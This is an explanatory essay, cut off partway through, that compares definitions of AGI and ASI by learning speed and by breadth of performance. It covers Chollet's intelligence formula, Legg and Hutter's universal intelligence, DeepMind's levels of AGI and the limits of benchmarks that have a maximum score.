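# Defining AGI and ASI by learning speed and breadth of performance, and the limits of tests with a maximum score

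## What AGI and ASI are meant to name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds the best humans by a wide margin at nearly every intellectual task where doing better is possible. Several companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, have said they intend to build AGI, according to *AGI*, a short note on definitions from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. There is much less agreement on how to tell whether they have succeeded.

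In everyday use, the terms AGI and ASI combine two ideas, that a system learns quickly and that it outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Anyone who wants to check a real system against that description has to decide whether it must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, which tasks count, which humans it has to beat, and by how much.

METR uses "AGI" only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. This definition is carefully worded, but it doesn't mention learning, so it is unclear whether a system that started out knowing no trade but learned each one in a week would qualify. METR also lists definitions that don't compare AI with people. One sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits, and another at 10% growth in world output. These figures are easy to check, but they depend on much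 besides intelligence. A firm could earn the profits with a system that is worse than most people at many things, and a very capable system could fall short because it had too few customers.

### Where the terms come from

The idea is older than the terms AGI and ASI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition settles three of the four decisions: the tasks are all intellectual activities, the comparison is with the cleverest humans, and the margin is wide. It doesn't mention learning. Good set the bar this high because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at all such activities could design better machines than humans can, and those machines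 could design better ones again. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion". Strictly, the argument requires the machine to surpass humans only at designing machines, which is far less than Good's definition requires.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition and wrote about "superhuman intelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later titled a book *Superintelligence*. ASI adds "artificial" to that word, just as AGI adds it to "general intelligence".

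The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud wanted a term for AI that could run a war economy without people. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over wherever industry or the armed forces would otherwise need a human mind, such as in managing a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud also doubted that they would stay level with people for long. A machine that reasoned as well as a person would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably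 mean surpassing human capability. If he was right, there is little gap between AGI and ASI, because a system that matched humans in reasoning would already exceed them in output.

The researchers who popularized the term did not know of Gubrud's paper when they chose it. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel says in an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that he thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it because he had nothing better.

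The people who put the term "AGI" into circulation had considered and rejected "strong AI" and "human-level intelligence". Goertzel's 2011 blog post *Who coined the term "AGI"?* gives two objections to "strong AI", the term Ray Kurzweil preferred. Its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The objection to "human-level intelligence", given in the preface to the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, is that people's competence varies so much between kinds of task that the human level is very hard to define. Most later definitions still use human performance as their standard. Goertzel also had doubts about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

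Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the term AGI exists as a reaction to "narrow AI". He said that a chess program could beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, but could do nothing else, so people began to ask for an AI that could do everything. This explanation fits Goertzel's circle well, since the preface to their book sets AGI against the dominance of narrow AI, but it fits Gubrud less well because he was concerned with the contrast with human workers, officers and engineers.

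Sutskever then argued that the reaction went too far. If AGI means a system that can already do everything, then a human being is not an AGI, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning throughout life. The superintelligence he has in mind is like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows very little yet and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. When Patel contrasted a mind that can learn to do every job in the economy with one that already knows how, Sutskever agreed that he meant the first.

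### Doing, learning and the range of tasks

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the same contrast to sort definitions of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Their scheme has two axes. The capability axis separates AI that can do tasks out of the box from AI that can learn to do them. The scope axis has four positions: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

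Published definitions of intelligence and AGI vary widely. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they meant every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019, François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a target with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at anything they do and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do at all.

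| Definition | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Anything computable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | What humans can do, in cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | What humans can do that is important, in economic terms |
| Chollet | Learn | Roughly what humans can do |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Anything important, within or beyond human reach |

Placing Chollet in the right-hand column requires some interpretation. His formula doesn't specify the scope of tasks, but he wants researchers to measure progress against human intelligence.

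Two systems can rank in opposite orders depending on whether AGI is defined by what a system can do or by how well it learns. For example, one system might have the skills of every existing profession but be unable to learn a new card game, while another starts with no skills but can master any job in a week. On the first day, only the skilled system meets OpenAI's definition, but the learner is far ahead by Chollet's measure. The distinction is less clear in practice, because real systems combine existing skills with some ability to learn, and learning can only be observed through improvements in performance.

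A definition's scope can be too broad as well as too narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues reject "anything computable" as an unreachable goal. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, proved in 1997 by David Wolpert and William Macready, under which no single learning or search method is best for every problem. They add that a system with finite energy to divide among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The energy argument is hard to dispute, but the theorem is weaker support than it seems. It concerns averages in which every possible problem counts equally, whereas Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight than complicated ones. On a weighted average like theirs, one system can do better than another overall. Legg and Hutter acknowledged, however, that their definition lacks a usable test.

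Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling human intelligence general. They argue that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and that outside that range people perform poorly without noticing it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of any of these, and that in practice they handle a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are largely making different claims. Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do without limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what people manage in a lifetime. Tests bear on the second claim, because every test has a time limit.

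Even definitions based on human tasks differ in which tasks they include. METR leaves out physical work. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which a system without a body would fail however well it reasons. These differences help explain why some researchers have been saying since 2023 that AGI has arrived, while others think it is decades away.

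### The vocabulary of measurement

Most definitions in use compare AI with people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as 500 mathematics problems with one mark for each right answer. The human baseline is the measured human performance with which an AI system's score is compared. If 200 people attempt those 500 problems and average 340 marks, the baseline is 68%. The reference group is the people whose performance sets the baseline. If those 200 people were first-year students, an AI score of 80% would beat their baseline, but a group of mathematics professors might set a baseline well above 80%.

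Whether a player counts as good at chess depends on the comparison group. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, is actually good at chess. He is superb compared with other people but not with the best programs, and writing a program that plays far better than he does is not particularly difficult with modern computers. A human baseline therefore gives no indication of how much better a task could be done.

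The task ceiling is the best performance that the task itself allows, whoever performs it. When someone adds up a column of figures, the ceiling is the correct total. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the task ceiling. Nobody knows the ceiling in chess, because nobody has worked out perfect play from the opening position, but the headroom must be at least as large as the best programs' lead over Magnus Carlsen.

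A test's ceiling is the highest score it can record. A school mathematics exam marked out of 100 gives the same 100 to a strong pupil and a great mathematician because it has no questions hard enough to separate them. Likewise, an examiner cannot tell from a full score alone whether an AI system matches the best humans or far exceeds them.

A competent adult who pays attention never loses at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), so the best human play is already at the task ceiling and no system can do better. If ASI has to outperform humans at every intellectual task, no system can ever qualify, and either the definition or the list of tasks has to change.

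## The view that intelligence is speed of learning

One alternative is to define intelligence by how quickly a system learns instead of how well it performs. A careful adult and a perfect program draw every game of noughts and crosses they play against each other, so we can't rank them by their results. But the adult may have needed only a dozen games to work out the right replies, while the program needed a programmer to list the right reply to every position. By this definition, the adult is more intelligent, even though neither can play any better.

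*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) states this view most precisely. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could aim at and use to measure their progress, though he did not claim it was the only true one. He thought that measuring performance alone had misled researchers.

### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that high skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. But an engineer can give a machine a skill without giving it any ability to acquire skills. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but neither the program nor their methods carried over to anything except similar board games.

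Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill by giving a system training data or built-in knowledge, which he calls "priors". If an engineer studies one kind of IQ-test question and writes a program to answer it, the engineer has solved the problem, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

Data can make a program skilled even if it hardly generalizes. For example, a program could store every situation it has met in a video game together with the right action, and in a new situation copy the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited recordings of the game, it could play extremely well, because nearly every new situation would closely resemble a stored one.

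Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

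In 2019 Chollet thought that all deep learning systems at the time worked roughly like the lookup program, though he allowed that later methods might generalize better. Whether or not he was right about deep learning, his argument requires only that two systems can reach the same score in very different ways, which is hard to deny.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into new skills, over a chosen scope of tasks. Without the subscripts that mark the particular system and task, his formula is:

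$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

- $I$ is the system's intelligence over the scope, and Avg means the average over every task $T$ in that scope.
- $\theta_T$ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as good enough at task $T$.
- $\omega_T$ (omega) is the value that whoever does the measuring places on reaching that level. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would give no value to tasks that have nothing to do with human life.
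- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one course of training that brings the system up to $\theta_T$, and $P_C$ is the probability that training takes that course. If the system sometimes fails to learn the task, these probabilities add up to less than one and its score falls.
- $GD$ is generalization difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the training covers.
- $P$ is the system's priors, or how much of the solution it contained before training.
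- $E$ is its experience, or how much useful new information the training offered it.

The last three quantities need a common unit, and Chollet takes one from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of something, $H$, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs the task well enough. $H(S)$ then measures how much there is to know about the task, and $H(S \mid X)$ measures how much is left to find out for a system that already has $X$. The definitions are:

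$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid A_t) - H(S \mid A_t, d_t) \right]$$

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, A_0)}{H(S)}$$

Here $A_0$ is the system before training, $A_t$ is the system at training step $t$, and $d_t$ is the data it receives at that step. $R$ is the shortest program that would have handled the training situations perfectly.

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these, and Chollet explains it with points on a line. A system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly. A task has high generalization difficulty when the simplest rule that fits past cases must be changed a lot to work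 on future ones. If the rule needs no change, $GD$ is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

Suppose two systems learn to diagnose engine faults and reach the same skill, one after 50 hours of practice and the other after 5,000. The solution is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 of those bits, so $P$ is 0.2. Each hour of practice offers 16 bits of useful information. The fast learner absorbs all of it and has the missing 800 bits after 50 hours, so $E$ is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only a hundredth of it. Information that a system fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up, so the slow learner's experience adds up to about 80,000 bits, and $E$ is about 80. Suppose also that $GD$ is 0.5 for both learners, and that there is a third system, an expert system whose builders wrote in the whole solution.

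| System | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner, 50 hours | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner, 5,000 hours | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Built-in expert, no practice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A performance test gives all three systems the same mark. By Chollet's measure, the fast learner scores about 80 times as much as the slow one, and the built-in expert scores zero. The expert and the fast learner both have a $P + E$ of 1, but the expert's $GD$ is zero because it had nothing left to work out.

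Nobody can carry out this calculation for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet mentions using a computable approximation. For practical comparisons, he requires that both systems can learn the same tasks and start with similar priors, and that the tester fixes a level of skill both can reach. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach that level. To compare machines with people, he would use tasks that require only the knowledge humans seem to have from birth, such as that objects persist and that agents have goals. He built a benchmark on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), an ancestor of the current ARC-AGI-3.

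In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word. The doubt is reasonable, because psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill they have accumulated. Chollet's formula deliberately leaves out accumulated skill, but a doctor with forty years of good judgement seems intelligent even if she now learns new software slowly.

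### From experts to learners

The idea of building a learner instead of an expert is older than Chollet's formula. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. But to measure progress, he suggested an "employment test", quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, which AI programs pass by performing the jobs that people ordinarily do. A company could pass it with a thousand separate programs, each built by hand for one job, without making anything educable.

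Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old is close to Nilsson's educable system, but Sutskever would call it superintelligent before it could pass an employment test. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he supported this with a story about two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second student to have the better career.

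Sutskever thinks AI models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. This would explain why a model could do well on hard tests and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. The explanation is a conjecture, and the story rests partly on his memory of a gifted fellow student. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified within days that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing.

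A bright fifteen-year-old is not usually thought of as superintelligent, so fast learning alone doesn't quite explain the label. Patel suggested that copies of one model might also need to learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do with their brains. Without this last step, each copy would only be very good at learning a job. The combined model could end up able to do every job in the economy, even if it never improved its own design. Sutskever thought that rapid economic growth was likely in that case, but that its speed was hard to predict.

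The 2026 proposal for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) uses speed of learning as its measure. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a goal for AI research must be achievable, consistent and measurable. They think definitions based on performance aren't measurable, because testers would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks. Definitions based on learning, they argue, have an obvious measure in how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They also cite Moravec's paradox, that walking is easy for people and hard for computers while chess is the reverse, as a sign of how specialized humans are.

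Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made its large gains by concentrating on one scientific problem. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the model's capacity, and some large models avoid this by sending different inputs to different groups of parameters. They conclude that different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry.

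The "no free lunch" theorem applies to learning as well as to performance. If no learning method is best for every problem, no system can be the fastest learner of everything. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting SAI to tasks that have utility, but they don't define utility, and a definition of AGI based on performance could use the same limit. Chollet draws a narrower lesson from the theorem, that a system can learn from data only by making assumptions about it. In his view, people learn quickly because of the assumptions they are born with.

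When resources are limited, a learner has an advantage over an expert in everything. It can wait to see which tasks come up and spend its resources on those, instead of acquiring every skill in advance, including ones nobody will ever ask for.

Hassabis and Musk object that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time. The objection looks weaker if intelligence is measured by speed, because allowing unlimited time would make a task learned in a week count the same as one learned in a million years. Hassabis and Musk are still right that people can learn far more kinds of thing than a chess program can, and speed at any one task doesn't measure that. A tester has to choose a range of tasks and average over them, as Chollet does, which partly brings back the endless list of tasks that Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to avoid.

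### Choosing a unit

Even on a single task, learning speed has to be measured in some unit. Suppose a person and a program both learn a card game to the same standard. The person plays 30 games over ten hours, at a wage of $30 an hour, with a brain that uses about 20 watts. The program plays a million games against itself in two hours, on computers that cost $20 an hour to rent and use 5 kilowatts.

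| Unit | Person | Program | Faster or cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 30 | 1,000,000 | Person |
| Hours | 10 | 2 | Program |
| Energy (kilowatt-hours) | 0.2 | 10 | Person |
| Money | $300 | $40 | Program |

These figures are invented, but the same problem arises in real comparisons. Chollet's formula counts information, which favours the person here. He lists other kinds of efficiency that could be added, including computation, time, energy and the risk a system runs while it learns. He chose information because he thought it was the most useful guide for research at the time, and he notes that it is often a proxy for energy and risk.

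Goldfeder and colleagues seem to measure learning speed by time, which separates them from Chollet more than they acknowledge. They describe their definition as closest to his, but they also praise systems that surpass humans through self-play or large-scale exploration in simulation. Such a system may finish training in an afternoon after playing more games than a person could in many lifetimes. It may be a fast learner by Goldfeder and colleagues' measure but not by Chollet's, because it needed so much data to acquire its skill.

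The best unit for measuring learning speed depends on the purpose. Someone training a system to treat a rare disease has few patients to learn from and can tolerate few mistakes, so examples and risk matter most. A company that can simulate its problem cheaply will care more about hours and money. A claim that one system learns faster than another must therefore specify the unit and the level of skill, since a system that passes quickly can still take a long time to reach mastery.

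Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, instead counts the decisions that people have to make for the system. Before training a model, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and the size of each learning step. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves fifty or more such choices, and sometimes several hundred. He defines a system as adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively on a wide range of tasks without settings chosen by people, and he proposes an adaptivity index based on this definition. He acknowledges that every existing system still needs some settings.

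Kriuk's measure accounts for human effort that the others leave out. A model that learns a task from ten examples looks less impressive if an engineer spent a month choosing the examples and the wording around them. But the measure tracks independence rather than speed, so a system could choose all its own settings and still need 5,000 hours to learn what another learned in 50.

### Whether pre-training counts

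Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. If the model then learns a new task from five examples, it could count as an extremely fast learner or an extremely slow one, depending on whether the pre-training text counts as experience.

Patel suggested to Sutskever that pre-training might be like about the first fifteen years of a person's life, which would make it experience. Or it might be like the three billion years of evolution that shaped the human brain, which would make it more like an inheritance, and we don't count evolution as part of the time a child takes to learn to read. Sutskever saw similarities with both but also large differences. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training and knows much less than a model, but understands what they do know more deeply.

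Sutskever also doubted that evolution explains how well people learn. Evolution may explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, because it gave humans such a good visual system. It is a weaker explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He inferred that humans have a better way of learning, not just a better starting point. This is plausible but not conclusive, because abilities that evolved for other purposes could also help with mathematics.

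In Chollet's formula, a model's score depends heavily on whether pre-training counts as priors or experience. Both are in the denominator, so pre-training counts against the model either way, but $P$ can never exceed 1, while $E$ has no upper limit. Suppose a task's solution is 1,000 bits long, and a model absorbs 600 of them during pre-training after being offered 60,000 bits of useful information. It then picks up the other 400 efficiently from practice. $P + E$ is 60.4 if pre-training counts as experience and 1 if it counts as priors. Counting it as priors also lowers the generalization difficulty, say from 0.5 to 0.2, because the model has less left to work out. The score still rises from about 0.008 to 0.2, so the same model looks about 24 times as intelligent.

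Chollet counts everything a system contains before it starts training on a task as part of its priors, which would include the results of pre-training. But he also lists pre-training among the ways developers can beat a test without showing any general ability. His practical solution is to compare only systems with similar priors. This is hard to apply to a language model and a person, because a model trained on much of the internet has very different priors from a newborn child. The best a tester can do is choose tasks on which that training gives little help and keep them secret from the developers.

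Extensive pre-training raises a harder problem for this view. A system that already had every skill anyone wanted would never need to learn. Chollet's measure would give it a score close to zero, but its owners would have little reason to care about that score. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when the aim is to do a task exactly as specified in advance, but he denies that it works for systems that have to handle situations their makers did not foresee.

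Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think no system could ever have every skill. Their "big world hypothesis", which they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains many other minds. Every system therefore works with rough approximations and has to keep correcting them for the part of the world it is in. This is a good reason to value learning, but how much learning matters depends on the work. It matters more for a personal assistant, who meets new things with every new employer, than for a system that checks arithmetic, which rarely meets anything new.

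### Learning that lasts

Correcting an approximation is of limited use if the correction disappears. A language model's knowledge is mostly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a user explains an unfamiliar card game, the model may be able to play straight away because the rules are in its context, the text it is currently working from, but its weights stay the same. In a new conversation, the user has to explain the rules again unless other software has saved them and puts them back into the context.

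Sutton says that the weights of today's large language models never change once people are using them, and he finds it odd to claim doctoral-level expertise for something that has stopped learning. Javed gives exceptions, such as Cursor's Tab autocomplete model. Cursor, a programming software company, collects data from many users and then updates the model's weights in one batch. Javed counts this as continual learning, or learning after release, but considers it inefficient because someone who wants to teach the model one specific thing has to compete with what thousands of other users are teaching it.

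Companies update models in batches because learning from one example at a time tends to damage what a model already knows, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Javed adds that developers could not simply apply these methods to an existing model, but would have to train a new one from scratch so that it learned how to keep learning along with everything else.

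Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious and solvable. Their interview offers informed opinion, not a measurement of how much current models retain. It is also debatable how much learning has to happen in the weights. One of the interviewers suggested that common skills could stay in the weights while personal details went into the context. Javed agreed that context could help, but thought the weights had to change too. He compared this to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk at first, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. Such relearning replaces the foundation of an old skill, which saved notes could hardly do.

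Chollet's formula doesn't separate lasting learning from temporary learning. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that a system starts every new task with only its built-in priors, although he says the definitions could be extended to a lifetime of learning. A system that kept everything it learned and one that forgot it overnight could therefore get the same score. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old has to retain what it learns, because becoming a doctor requires building on earlier learning. To find out whether a system does this, a tester would have to teach it a skill, give it other things to learn for a few weeks, and then check whether it still had that skill and its older ones.

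## The view that intelligence is performance across nearly all tasks

The best argument for defining AGI and ASI by performance is that a system's effects on employers, governments and competitors depend on what it does, not on how it came to do it. A company that hands its bookkeeping to an AI system saves the same wages, and its bookkeepers lose their jobs, whether the system learned the work in a week or its developers spent five years building the skill in. A government under cyberattack has to deal with what the attacking system can do, and a firm loses customers to a rival's better product however the rival produced it.

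In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) accept that, by this argument, even a lookup table could count as intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that held conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table, to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they wouldn't care how such a table worked if it really could solve a huge range of problems, whereas Chollet would not credit it with any intelligence.

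The two views overlap, because learning is also something a system can do well or badly. An employer who expects the job to change next year will want to know how the system copes with unfamiliar work, and a definition based on performance can include such work among its tasks. Such a definition still differs from Chollet's measure because it doesn't lower a system's score for the practice it has already had.

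### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of intelligence that would apply to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people. A relative score like this would not suit machines, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines keeps changing.

They start with an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. One of their example environments is a playground slide. In each round, the player at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting in round $k$ earns $1/2^{k+4}$. Climbing in round $k$ earns nothing, but the player slides down in the next round and earns $1/2^{k+1}$. A player who considers only the immediate reward always rests and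 collects 1/16 in total, while one who climbs at every opportunity collects 1/3.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected total reward, added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
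- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment $\mu$, such as 1/3 for the player who keeps climbing the slide.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an examiner who asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 on an IQ test expects the answer 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because they assume the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents, on average, for doing the same.

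Each additional bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect result in the 20-bit environment therefore adds no more to the total than an improvement of a thousandth in the 10-bit one.

On this scale Deep Blue scores very low, because it plays one complicated game superbly but fails at everything else. A crude learner that only records which actions have worked would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the maximum score. It considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected future results. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information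 from the senses.

Nobody can calculate the score because, like Chollet's, it depends on finding a shortest program. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can keep improving its estimate but cannot in general confirm how close it is. A practical test would have to sample environments and use a substitute for $K$. One candidate, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, counts a program's running time as well as its length.

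The length of the shortest program also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to reverse the order of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for very capable systems and simple languages, and acknowledge they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on making good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

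The weights also fit badly with the reasons people care about performance. If the shortest program for chess is 500 bits longer than the one for the slide, chess counts for $1/2^{500}$ as much. Almost any paid job is more complicated still, so a system could be hopeless at tax law without any noticeable effect on its score. A system with a very high score would probably still be impressive, because it would have to discover the rules of a vast number of unfamiliar environments for itself. But an employer couldn't tell from the score whether the system could do a particular job.

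### Levels of performance and generality

Sixteen years later, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a definition that again compares machines with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system separately for performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a tester would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

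| Level | Minimum performance | Example limited to one kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess program Stockfish |

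A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the skilled adults. On the generality axis, a system is narrow if it handles a clearly limited set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging on most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI". A general system at the Superhuman level would be an ASI.

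This scheme helps clarify disagreements about AGI. Some people who said in 2023 that AGI already existed were talking about level 1, while Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's definition is closest to level 4. They rate a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a system held back by a court order would keep its level.

The generality axis has far less detail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality differently in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, they objected that a system could only be rated narrow or general, and proposed five grades based on how many tasks it has mastered and how varied those tasks are. The objection seems right, because with only two grades, a system that can do twenty kinds of office work may get the same rating as one that plays a single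 board game.

Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system has to pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are also inconsistent across tasks and we still call them generally intelligent. They call for a benchmark that testers would keep adding to, but don't publish one. Their definition is easier to use against a claim of AGI than in support of one, because a tester only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

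### Ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does list the abilities an AGI needs. It must match a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities, which are drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory over decades by giving people many different tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. Abilities whose scores do so form a group, such as short-term memory or visual processing.

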